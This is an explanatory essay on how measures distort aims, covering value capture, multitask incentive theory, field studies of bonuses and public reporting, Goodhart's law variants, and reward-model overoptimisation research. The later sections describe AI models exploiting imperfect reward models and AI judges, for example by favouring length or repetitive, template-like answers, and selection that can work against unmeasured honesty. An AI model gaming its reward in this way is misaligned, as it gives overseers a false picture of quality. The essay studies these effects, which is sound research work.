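When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale, as most new climbers do, and it made him miserable. So he started looking for the most elegant climbs and tried to move through them with as much control as he could. He came home from those trips rested and happy. Other climbers do well by pursuing difficulty, so each climber needs room to adjust their aims.

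A metric is hard for an individual to adjust. A Fitbit's owner can't change what it counts as a step, and an applicant can't reweight the magazine's formula for everyone else. Institutions refine their metrics so that officials can record, add up and compare results across thousands of people. Someone who adopts such a metric as a personal value therefore gets a goal that suits the institution's record-keeping and would suit her only by luck.

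This is why Nguyen thinks value capture is more than a mistake about means. The confused shop manager picks a bad way to make customers loyal, whereas the younger Nguyen may have picked excellent ways to climb the rankings, and his problem was that he had made climbing them his purpose. This is also why he thinks consent doesn't remove the problem. He compares value capture to accepting the licence agreement on a phone, where the user can accept or refuse the whole agreement but can't change a line. He has also considered the argument that control over one's own values is good in itself, but says he is undecided about it.

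Value capture complicates the rough test of asking people whether they would make the same sacrifice again. The two friends with the Fitbits might sincerely say yes, and the test would then count their steps as an open priority, even though the priority came from the device. Based on Nguyen's argument, one could ask how life goes for people who live by the number. For an individual, years of boredom are fairly good evidence that something is wrong. It's much harder to identify similar evidence for a law school or a state legislature, though people in a county without a lawyer might be able to provide some.

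### In defence of the simpler goal

Many people knowingly choose a simpler goal. They buy a Fitbit or use Duolingo, a language-learning app, because they know points will get them to do what they already wanted to do. Nguyen accepts this, saying that value capture isn't always wrong and that it trades fine tuning for efficiency.

But Nguyen may overestimate how much fine-tuning most people give up when they adopt a metric. A man who has spent ten years on the sofa has no carefully developed love of trail running to lose when he starts counting steps, and without the count he would probably stay on the sofa. Nguyen himself needed the difficulty scale to get started as a climber, and only later found out what he liked. A crude goal can take people far enough to form a better one, though some get stuck. Nguyen has heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit for their health or happiness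 and realised years later they had forgotten about those aims. We can't tell from such conversations how many others moved on to better goals or simply became healthier.

Large groups also need goals that everyone understands in the same way. In a slightly fictionalised story from his own university, Nguyen and his colleagues wanted to protect the humanities from budget cuts. They set themselves two targets, 5% more faculty posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would have liked to push for creative work as well, but the group was so large that it had to leave this out, because nobody could have tracked it over the years as representatives changed. He calls it value swamping when such targets come to dominate what the members care about.

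He thinks this loss is worth accepting for problems such as climate change and vaccination, where millions of people have to act together. It's harder to see what anyone gains if we all value exercise or music in the same way. So he proposes a kind of federalism, in which people share some values on the largest scale and leave others to small communities or individuals. That is sensible, but the law schools show how hard it would be to maintain. A dean can decide that the ranking matters only for recruitment, and then lose the donations that pay for everything else. Donors and employers would have to limit their use of the ranking too.

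Nguyen's argument is less helpful on self-serving judgement. He compares standard metrics with values that people have tailored by honest reflection, but people also tailor their values to their own convenience. Without figures, a dean can say that his school serves the community, and nobody can check whether any graduates went to work there. An applicant with no lawyers in the family may not be able to visit six campuses or ring up former students, but she can learn something from a published employment rate that the brochure would leave out. The official who measures land in hides can also favour his cousin by deciding that the cousin's family needs an unusually large one. Campbell also had a low opinion of administrators' judgement.

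A number can correct people who wrongly believe they are doing well, without anyone mistaking it for the aim. A manager who is sure that his customers adore him only has to treat a survey score of 4.1 as evidence of what they think. But he has to take the score seriously, and if he remembers that every measure is imperfect, he always has a reason not to. An honest dean can use that reason to discount a misleading rank, but a lazy dean can also use it to discount an accurate one.

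## Rewarded measures and the work nobody counts

A dean who follows the law school rankings only to keep his donors can still tell the measure from the aim. Economists mostly study people like him, who do more of whatever earns a reward. The usual starting point is a model that Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure results and pay for those.

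In earlier models, the worker had a single task. The employer wanted more effort, but the worker disliked the risk of being paid for measured results, which depend partly on luck. A good contract balanced effort against risk. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker has several tasks, or one task with several sides. A bonus then also draws the worker's attention to whatever earns the bonus and away from everything else.

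They illustrate this with a controversy over paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to teach the basic skills on the test, and preferred a fixed wage. The opponents' worry cannot be represented in a model with one task, but in a model with two tasks they can be right, though only under certain conditions.

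### Ten hours and two tasks

Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to prepare lessons. She spends e₁ hours on material for the test and e₂ hours on discussion and writing, which nobody tests. Her score equals e₁. The true value of her work is √(e₁e₂), so her pupils need some of both.

| Hours on tested work | Hours on untested work | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
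| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If she finds both kinds of work equally tiring, even a tiny bonus for the score moves her to the bottom row. The head teacher sees the score double, but the value of the lessons falls to zero.

The square root makes the shift especially harmful in this example. If the two kinds of work could replace each other, so that the true value was half the total hours, it would be 5 in every row and the shift would do no harm. The example also assumes that every hour spent on one task is taken from the other. But a teacher can work eleven hours instead of ten, and her work on one task may help with the other.

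### When one task makes the other easier

Holmstrom and Milgrom deal with this by looking at what effort costs the worker. A simple version for the teacher is

C = ½e₁² + ½e₂² + c·e₁e₂

The first two terms mean that each task gets more tiring the longer she does it. The number c describes how the tasks interact. If c is positive, an hour on one task makes the next hour on the other more tiring, and economists call the tasks substitutes. If c is negative, work on one makes the other easier, and they are complements. For example, a teacher marking maths homework may discover which pupils can't read the questions, which helps her teach them to write.

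Suppose she also gets some satisfaction, worth k, from each hour of either task, and a bonus of a for each hour of tested work. She adds hours to each task until the next hour costs her as much as it brings in:

e₁ + c·e₂ = k + a

e₂ + c·e₁ = k

The second equation rearranges to e₂ = k − c·e₁, so the bonus's effect on the untested work depends on c. When the bonus raises e₁, e₂ falls if c is positive and rises if c is negative. If c is zero, e₂ stays the same, so the untested work is neglected but not displaced by the tested work.

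The table shows the results for c = 0.5 and c = −0.5. The value of k is 7.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so that the teacher starts at five hours of each task in both.

| Bonus | Score | Untested hours, substitutes | True value, substitutes | Untested hours, complements | True value, complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 4 | 5.3 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 5.2 | 7 | 7.9 |
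| 6 | 13 | 1 | 3.6 | 9 | 10.8 |

A head teacher who sees only the score can't tell whether the untested work has nearly vanished or nearly doubled, because the score is the same in both cases.

Even when the tasks are substitutes, the smallest bonus slightly raises the value of the teacher's lessons. It displaces an hour of untested work, but she now works eleven hours in total. Larger bonuses undo this gain. So displacing some untested work doesn't prove that the bonus was a mistake, at least if the employer cares about the combined result.

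Complements in this sense are different from aims that are worth little without each other, as tested and untested work are under the square root. The teacher may still drop the untested work, because her bonus depends on the score and not on the true value. She keeps it up only if it takes her little effort or she enjoys it.

### Why a weak incentive can be best

For a case where the second task is impossible to measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus rate:

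a = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what one more hour of each task is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is the interaction between the tasks, which is c in the teacher's case. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more tiring, and both are 1 for her. In the denominator, σ² is the amount of luck in the measurement, and r is how much the worker dislikes risk.

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the number of untested hours lost for each extra tested hour. For the teacher whose tasks are substitutes, it is a half. If the score contains no luck and the next hour of either task is worth the same to the school, this teacher's best bonus is half what it would be without the second task. With complements, the best bonus is one and a half times what it would be without the second task. If the tasks are substitutes and an untested hour is worth more than twice a tested one, the formula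 gives a negative bonus, which would mean paying the teacher for lower scores. Teachers can usually lower scores without effort, so the school would do best to offer no bonus.

A more accurate test reduces σ², which makes a bonus less risky for the teacher, but the loss of untested work remains in the formula's numerator. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the best bonus for a useful activity can be zero even if the employer can measure that activity perfectly.

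Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case is a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether he is courteous, careful and helpful with advice. Suppose that the builder will happily work up to a certain number of hours for a flat fee, that he doesn't mind how he divides them, and that a job done without care is worthless. Any bonus for finishing on time then makes him put all his effort into speed, so the best contract is a flat fee with no bonus, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. This would explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion, although delays are common and distressing. Commercial construction contracts often do reward it, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to more standardised work that lets the buyer check quality separately. They also suggest that homeowners keep changing the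 design, which would nullify a deadline anyway.

The argument for flat pay holds only if people will do worthwhile work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy their job up to a point. If the builder would do no work without a bonus, a flat fee buys nothing, and a rushed kitchen may be better than no kitchen.

Companies seem to behave as the model predicts. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business and so has a reason to look after it, whereas a manager on commission would be tempted to run it down. They also conclude that an employer should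 put easily measured tasks in one person's job and the rest in another's, and give strong incentives only to the first person.

But researchers have to measure unrewarded work to find out whether bonuses damage it, because a pay structure that fits the theory doesn't show that they do.

### Losses where tasks compete

Factories are a good place to test this because researchers can inspect the goods. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues ran a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories. A bonus for each piece raised the quantity workers produced but lowered the quality, which earned them nothing extra. This closely matches the situation in the model, since a worker who hurries has less time to be careful.

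In April 2002 the US government began publishing report cards on nursing homes in six pilot states, and in November it extended them to the whole country. Homes received no bonus for good scores, but good scores could attract families choosing a home. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that demand became sensitive to the published measures. Homes improved on the aspects of quality that the report cards covered and got worse on those they left out. Lu found no sign that homes had cut staff or other inputs, so they seem to have shifted effort toward the measured aspects rather than saved money.

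Some of the effect sizes come from a separate paper, Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, which covers 5,434 homes inspected between January and September 2002. Inspectors check roughly 190 points covering quality of care, quality of life and administration, and issue a citation wherever a home falls below the minimum standard. The report cards drew mostly on quality of care. Lu compared homes inspected before April with those inspected after, in both the pilot states and other states, and used the changes in the other states to estimate what would have happened in the pilot states without the report cards.

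One of the published measures, the share of residents with bladder and bowel problems, fell by about one percentage point from an average of 4.6 percent. Lu found no clear change in three others, including the share who needed help with daily activities. That share is hard to reduce, because good nursing can't enable a resident who is unable to move to dress herself. Citations rose by 1.2 per inspection. The increase was in citations for quality of life and administration, while those for unreported aspects of quality of care hardly changed.

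A charitable mission apparently gives little protection against this pressure when money depends on the published figures. Lu found no detectable difference between nonprofit and for-profit homes in how they responded. Among nonprofits, those that relied more on donations were more likely to do worse on the unreported measures, although only about half of the nonprofits had reported how much they received.

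The 1.2 may partly reflect stricter inspections in the pilot states, because visits to the government's web page on nursing-home quality increased tenfold and the attention may have influenced inspectors. A citation for poor record-keeping also isn't equivalent to a resident regaining bladder control. Lu warns against concluding that overall quality fell, because the report cards may have covered what mattered most for residents' health. "Unreported" is also slightly misleading, since anyone could look up the citations, although they were much harder to find and compare.

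Werner, Konetzka and colleagues (2009), in *Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care*, used data from 1999 to 2005 to study patients recovering in nursing homes after a hospital stay. The homes improved a little on the published measures, but not on broader outcomes such as how often patients had to return to hospital. This looks more like neglect of those outcomes than displacement.

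Even small improvements of this kind may partly reflect changes in reporting rather than better care, because homes supply much of the data for these measures. *Accuracy of infection reporting in US nursing home ratings* cites two national studies that checked such data for long-stay residents against insurance claims. Homes had recorded only 57.5% of falls with a major injury and 59.7% of pressure ulcers that led to a hospital stay. Inspectors' citations don't rely on homes' own reports, but they can also mislead. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a working paper by Chen and Dillender (2025), found that homes improve staffing and care for an inspection and drop nearly all of the improvement once it ends. The uncounted work here is the same care on days without an inspection. If care only returns to its old level, residents benefit briefly and are no worse off afterward, but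 the inspection makes care during the rest of the year look better than it is.

In 2004, England began offering family practices strong financial rewards for meeting targets on specific activities, such as controlling the blood pressure of patients with heart disease. *Effect of Financial Incentives on Incentivised and Non-Incentivised Clinical Activities* (Doran and colleagues, 2011) used the records of about 650,000 patients at 148 practices to follow 42 activities, 23 of which earned money and 19 of which didn't. It projected each activity's earlier trend forward to estimate how it would have gone without the scheme.

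In the first year, improvement sped up for 22 of the 23 paid activities. It then levelled off, but 14 of them were still above their projected level by the third year. The unpaid activities showed no overall effect in the first year but had fallen significantly below projection by the third. A one-year evaluation would have shown the large gains and missed this decline.

The projection is the weak point. Practices had been improving before 2004, but improvement tends to slow as a practice runs out of patients who aren't yet getting the right care. That could explain some of the shortfall in unpaid activities, and there was no group of similar English practices outside the scheme to compare them with. A rate can also be below its projection while still rising, though the shortfall is a loss for the patients who miss out.

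### Gains beyond the rewarded task

A large experiment in Indian schools had a better result. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) randomly assigned 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh to three equal groups. In the first, each teacher could earn a bonus for improving her own pupils' maths and language scores. In the second, the bonus depended on the whole school's improvement. The third had no bonuses. The average bonus was small, around 3% of annual pay.

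After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. A gain of 0.27 would move a typical pupil from the middle of the comparison group to about the 61st percentile. Pupils in the bonus schools were also ahead by 0.11 standard deviations in science and 0.18 in social studies, although teachers earned no bonus for those subjects.

Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a projected trend. The most likely explanation is that the subjects are complements. A child who has learned to read can learn from a science book, even if her teacher spends no more time on science. Pupils in the bonus schools also did better both on routine questions and on questions that required them to apply an idea in an unfamiliar form. This makes it less likely that teachers had only drilled pupils in the test format.

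But critics of teacher bonuses usually worry less about science and social studies than about whether children become more curious or speak up more in class, which nobody in this experiment measured. All the field evidence has this limitation, because researchers can only study unrewarded work if they have some way to measure it. They can measure the care that doctors record in a patient's notes, even if nobody pays for it, but the notes don't show whether the doctor listened properly, and listening may well suffer more.

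### What separates the cases

The nursing homes allow an unusually fair comparison because the same homes responded to the same report cards, yet only some of their unreported work got worse, while the rest held steady. Lu tentatively explains this with Holmstrom and Milgrom's distinction. Some unreported care shares staff and routines with the work that improves the published measures. For example, helping a resident to the bathroom on time probably improves a published measure and also protects her skin. This benefit may have roughly offset the staff time lost to the published measures. An afternoon of music needs the same staff but overlaps much less with the work that improves those measures.

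This explanation can fit any result, because the tasks can be called complements if unreported care improves and substitutes if it gets worse. Testing it would require classifying the tasks before the reward begins, perhaps by following staff for a few days to see which jobs they do together and which they put off when busy. The classification might also depend on how a school or home organises its work. Science and reading may be complements for a teacher who has the same class all day, but separate departments might compete for timetable hours.

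The effect of a bonus also depends on spare capacity. The teacher with ten hours in the earlier example might instead spend three on tested work, three on untested work and four on nothing useful. A bonus can lead her to fill the idle hours with tested work. Her score then rises from 3 to 7 and the true value rises from 3 to about 4.6, while untested work stays at three hours. She has to cut untested work to do more tested work only after the idle time runs out.

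The schools in Andhra Pradesh probably had a lot of slack of this kind, since about a quarter of the teachers were absent on a typical day. The bonuses didn't reduce absence, but teachers in the bonus schools reported setting more homework and holding extra classes, so they seem to have done more while they were there. An English doctor with a ten-minute appointment has less slack. Some practices may have met the first targets by hiring nurses or working longer. That would help explain why the unpaid activities suffered only later, but we can't confirm this from Doran and colleagues' figures.

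The size of the reward may also explain part of the difference. In the model, a small bonus can raise total value even when tasks compete, but a large one lowers it. A bonus of 3% is small, and the English scheme put a much larger share of a practice's income at stake. But the two settings differ in almost everything else, so this comparison shows only that the results are consistent with the model. A convincing test would randomly assign bonuses of different sizes to similar workplaces and track the unrewarded work for several years.

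Whether rewarding a score helps or harms unmeasured work depends a good deal on how people can raise it. A teacher whose pupils face unfamiliar questions has to teach them to understand the subject, which also helps them in other lessons. If the same twenty questions come up every year, she can teach the answers, which helps with nothing else. Factory workers could raise their count just by hurrying. A broad measure that is hard to raise by shortcuts is therefore more likely to encourage effort that also helps unmeasured work, while a narrow one leaves more ways to raise the score at the expense of that work.

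Attention works much like hours here, and Holmstrom and Milgrom treat the two as the same thing. The mapmaker has no bonus, but if she has a week to finish, an afternoon spent raising BVAP from 49.6% to 50.2% leaves her less time to find out where the neighbourhoods are. She would learn about them if she raised BVAP by walking the streets and talking to residents. Her software makes it much quicker to swap blocks on a screen, so for her the two aims probably compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model doesn't cover an AI team choosing among saved checkpoints, because nobody's effort has to change.

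## What selecting for a high score does to everything else

When an AI team picks the top scorer from forty saved checkpoints, its choice affects every quality of the final model, including those the team never measured, even though it doesn't change how anyone works.

### The best of a hundred

Suppose that each option's score is

S = V + E

where V is its true value and E is error, meaning anything that moves the score without making the option better, such as a lucky set of questions. V and E are independent, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The variances add up, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

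The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. V and E contribute equally to the differences between scores, so each accounts for half of the winner's score on average. The winner's expected true value is therefore about 1.77, which is much better than a typical option's but only half the winner's expected score.

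If an unmeasured aim U is also normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the winner's expected U is 2.51 times the correlation between U and S.

| Options | Winner's score | Winner's true value | U at correlation −0.5 | U at correlation 0 | U at correlation +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | −0.77 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | −1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.62 | 0 | 1.62 |

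Say U is honesty. If honesty has no correlation with the score, the winner is on average as honest as a checkpoint picked at random, which is neglect. If the correlation is −0.5, the highest-scoring of 100 checkpoints is expected to be less honest than about 89% of them, which is displacement. If it is +0.5, the team can expect an unusually honest model without having tested for honesty.

These comparisons are with a random pick. A team loses more if it would otherwise have asked a perceptive tester, and may lose nothing if it would have chosen the model with the nicest demo. The selection can still be worthwhile despite the displacement. If V and U matter equally, the winner at −0.5 is ahead overall by 1.77 − 1.25 = 0.52.

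Whether a better test would help depends on the source of the negative correlation. If raters like flattery, and dishonest checkpoints get a larger E as a result, a test without that error would stop selecting against honesty. But suppose V is thoroughness and U is brevity, and the whole correlation comes from a real conflict between them. Removing the error would then lower the winner's expected U from −1.25 to −1.77, because the team would select thorough models more effectively.

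These results assume normal errors, which are rarely very large. Suppose instead that the score equals V exactly, except that one option in 1,000 has a fault that adds 20 points. The winner's expected true value is about 1.5 for the best of 10 and 2.3 for the best of 100, but only about 1.4 for the best of 1,000. A pool that large probably contains a faulty option, which outscores every option without the fault, whatever its true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the aim, from a strong one, under which it harms the aim.

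### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort such failures by what breaks the link between a measure and an aim.

When a score is the true value plus an error (S = V + E), selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. This effect is called regressional. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not better than the rest by as much as his height suggests.

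*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount each score for its likely error. In the example above, halving every score would give the team the right expectations, but the team would still pick the same checkpoint. Discounting changes the choice only if some scores are more reliable than others. For example, a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a score of 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 2, so the team would pick the checkpoint with the lower original score.

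*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of the list, argues that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law. The arithmetic gives that view some support. The average V is half of S whether S is 1 or 3.55, so the relationship hasn't collapsed, and people who took the score at face value were expecting too high a V.

In the extremal variant, the relationship does change, because selection reaches cases unlike the ones where people checked the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant describe wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. Someone who learned on ordinary days how readings relate to damage would underestimate the damage in the worst storms.

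The causal variant occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the aim. If a teacher simply raises her pupils' grades, the average goes up, but the pupils haven't learned any more.

In the adversarial variant, other people with their own aims exploit the measure. The usual example, which may not be true, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the bounty. The banks that invented deposits outside Goodhart's monetary targets would also fit here, as would the teacher if she changed the grades to satisfy a head teacher who judged her by them.

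Selection alone can produce only the regressional and extremal variants, so those are the ones to expect when choosing among finished checkpoints, at least if nobody built them with the test in mind.

### When valued things share a resource

The correlation of −0.5 was arbitrary, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a reason to expect a negative correlation in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. The things people value often compete for the same limited resources. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of divided effort, except that the resource can be anything, not just a worker's effort.

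In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and relies on a machine, which they call a robot, to improve them. They assume that:

- the person always prefers more of each attribute;
- the attributes share a limited resource, so at the limit more of one means less of another;
- the robot's score counts only some of the attributes, and rises with each of those;
- the robot keeps changing the world until the score is as high as it can go.

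Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the page are limited, so the model caps the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers count only revenue and engagement in the score.

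Suppose the site begins with 1 on each counted attribute and 7 on each of the others.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises in every row. Total value rises at first, because revenue and engagement were so low that improving them took little from the uncounted attributes, and then drops below where it started. In the last step, each counted attribute gains 0.07 while each uncounted one loses 1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated the example with every possible pair of counted attributes, and total value ended below its starting point each time.

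The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every uncounted attribute is at its minimum there. If well-being were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise revenue. That would raise the score, so the world would not yet be in its final state.

Their main theorem is stronger. Total value eventually falls below any chosen level if two further conditions hold. First, the possible states at or above that level must form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. Second, at least one uncounted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

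The argument starts from any chosen level of total value. Every possible state at or above that level is called acceptable, and compactness guarantees that one of these states has the highest score among them. From that state, lowering an uncounted attribute a little frees resources to raise a counted one. The score is then higher than in any acceptable state, so the new state must be unacceptable. A robot that keeps raising its score will eventually get past this point, whichever attributes the designers chose to count.

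The theorem is only as strong as its assumptions, and real cases can break each of them:

- If the uncounted attributes can't fall very far, the damage is limited. In the table, well-being stops at 0 and total value at 14.1.
- If the exchange rate never gets worse, total value may not fall at all. Suppose the four attributes themselves, rather than their squares, could add up to at most 20. The robot would still drive diversity to its minimum, but every point lost there would be a point gained elsewhere, and the total would stay at 20. Diversity suffers displacement, though the person who wanted it is no worse off overall.
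- If the attributes help one another, the proof breaks down. A site whose community left when it was unhappy couldn't raise revenue by making people miserable. The Indian pupils who did better in science when teachers earned bonuses for maths and language were probably a case of this kind.
- If the robot stops early, the person may come out ahead. The best row in the table is the second, but nothing in the score marks it as the place to stop.

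Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two changes to the set-up. One stops the robot from affecting anything the score doesn't count, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. But it is hard to know everything the robot must leave alone. The restriction can also be too strict. The site in the table starts with its resource used up, so it couldn't improve at all without giving up some diversity or well-being.

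The other option is to let the person change the score as the world changes, so that it counts the attributes that currently offer the most value for the resource they use. This guarantees improvement if the robot moves slowly enough between updates and doesn't waste resources. But someone then has to keep track of the community's well-being, which the designers left out of the score because it was so hard to measure.

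A team with forty checkpoints faces little risk of the harm the theorem describes, because it can choose among only forty states of the world. The theorem's assumptions fit better when a computer adjusts a model over thousands of steps, each meant to raise the score.

### What happened when researchers over-optimised reward models

AI developers often train language models by asking people to choose between pairs of answers, training a reward model to predict the choices, and using its score to improve the language model's answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far this optimization can go before the answers get worse.

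Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge answers at every stage would have been too expensive. They treated the large model's "gold" score as the truth, used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then sought high scores from the smaller models in two ways. In best-of-n, they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they changed the language model itself to raise its answers' scores.

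They measured the distance from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely the old and new models are to give each answer. With d as its square root, the gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly answers improve at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation lowers the gold score. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, it is 1.18 for the best of 100 answers, peaks at 1.25 for the best of about 1,400, and falls to 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Someone watching only the smaller model's score would see it rise throughout.

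Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they extended the test to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount.

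Errors like those in S = V + E can't explain why the gold score fell, because there a higher score always means a higher expected value. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to the extremal variant. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

A fall from the peak means that stopping earlier would have given better answers. Displacement would require the answers to become worse than if nobody had used the reward model. With the invented values, that would happen only when picking the highest-scoring of about 200 billion answers. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they really want, because it defined the gold model's scores as correct.

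Those experiments used GPT-3 series models, which are now very old, but later researchers have found the same rise and fall in other setups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that learn from people's choices without a separate reward model. The researchers used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted surprisingly well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape probably doesn't mean much. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem.

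In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to score well with one AI judge can eventually lower its score with another. They trained a model on medical questions, using a cheap judge to score its answers against a written list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. By step 600, the gap between the two scores had grown from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

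A harsher judge would give lower marks throughout, so harshness alone can't explain why one score fell as the other rose. Yang and colleagues admit their main test can't rule out that the stronger judge may have made more mistakes as the answers changed. But they also found that the answers had become more repetitive and template-like, which suggests real exploitation of the criteria. Randomly leaving out some criteria at each step reduced the drop on science questions to between 16 and 18 points.

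The decline may not always occur within the range that developers use. *APLOT* (2025) reports that with its more robust reward model, the gold score kept rising throughout the tested range. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the method's own developers, and the gold score could still fall beyond that range. Comparing scores from different reward models is also risky. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models in a best-of-n test. A standard reward model gave its chosen answers higher scores than the other two gave theirs, but the gold model rated the standard model's answers lowest.

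How far a score can usefully be pushed depends on how much data went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score each made possible. That best score grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost as well.

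The theory of Aouad and colleagues applies to the earlier case of picking the best of a hundred. It treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution and limits how good a choice one can make from a limited set of comparisons. The expected gain can't exceed σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of true value and K is the KL divergence. The number of comparisons sets a second limit of the same kind. Once K is well above the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. Aouad and colleagues also used a large model as the gold standard, so they have not tested this with people.

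### Fairness scores for district maps

A computer can search for district maps in much the same way, using the number of seats one party would win as the score. Some reformers hope to limit this by requiring every map to fall within set bounds on a measure of partisan fairness.

The efficiency gap compares how many votes each party wastes. Every vote for a losing candidate counts as wasted, and so does every vote for a winner beyond half the votes in the district.

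| District | Votes for A | Votes for B | Wasted by A | Wasted by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | 35 | 65 | 35 | 15 |
| 5 | 35 | 65 | 35 | 15 |
| Total | 250 | 250 | 100 | 150 |

The efficiency gap is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes divided by all votes, here (150 − 100)/500, or 10% in A's favour. The measure's inventors treated a map as suspect if its gap exceeded 8%, which every possible map of this state does. When all districts have equal turnout, the gap equals A's seat share minus 50%, less twice the amount by which A's vote share exceeds 50%. With an even vote and five seats, one party has to win at least three, so the gap is always at least 10% in that party's favour.

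In *Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric* (2024), Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett tested whether such bounds stop a search from finding extreme maps. They used past election results and 18 sets of districts, covering Congress and both state chambers in six states. Their program started from one map, made ten random changes in a row, kept whichever map gave the chosen party the most seats, and continued from there for 5,000 steps. Other researchers had designed this method to find as many majority-minority districts as possible in Louisiana. Ratliff and colleagues ran it first with no fairness bound, then with each of four measures held within bounds.

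One of the four was the mean-median difference, a party's vote share in the middle district minus its average share across districts. The efficiency gap's inventors had suggested 8% only for their own measure, but Ratliff and colleagues also applied it to the mean-median difference to keep the comparison consistent.

| Map and seats | Party | Most seats, no bound | Efficiency gap within 8% | Mean-median difference within 8% |
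|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Congress (36) | Republican | 34 | 30 | 34 |
| | Democratic | 16 | 13 | 16 |
| Michigan, Congress (13) | Republican | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| | Democratic | 10 | 8 | 10 |
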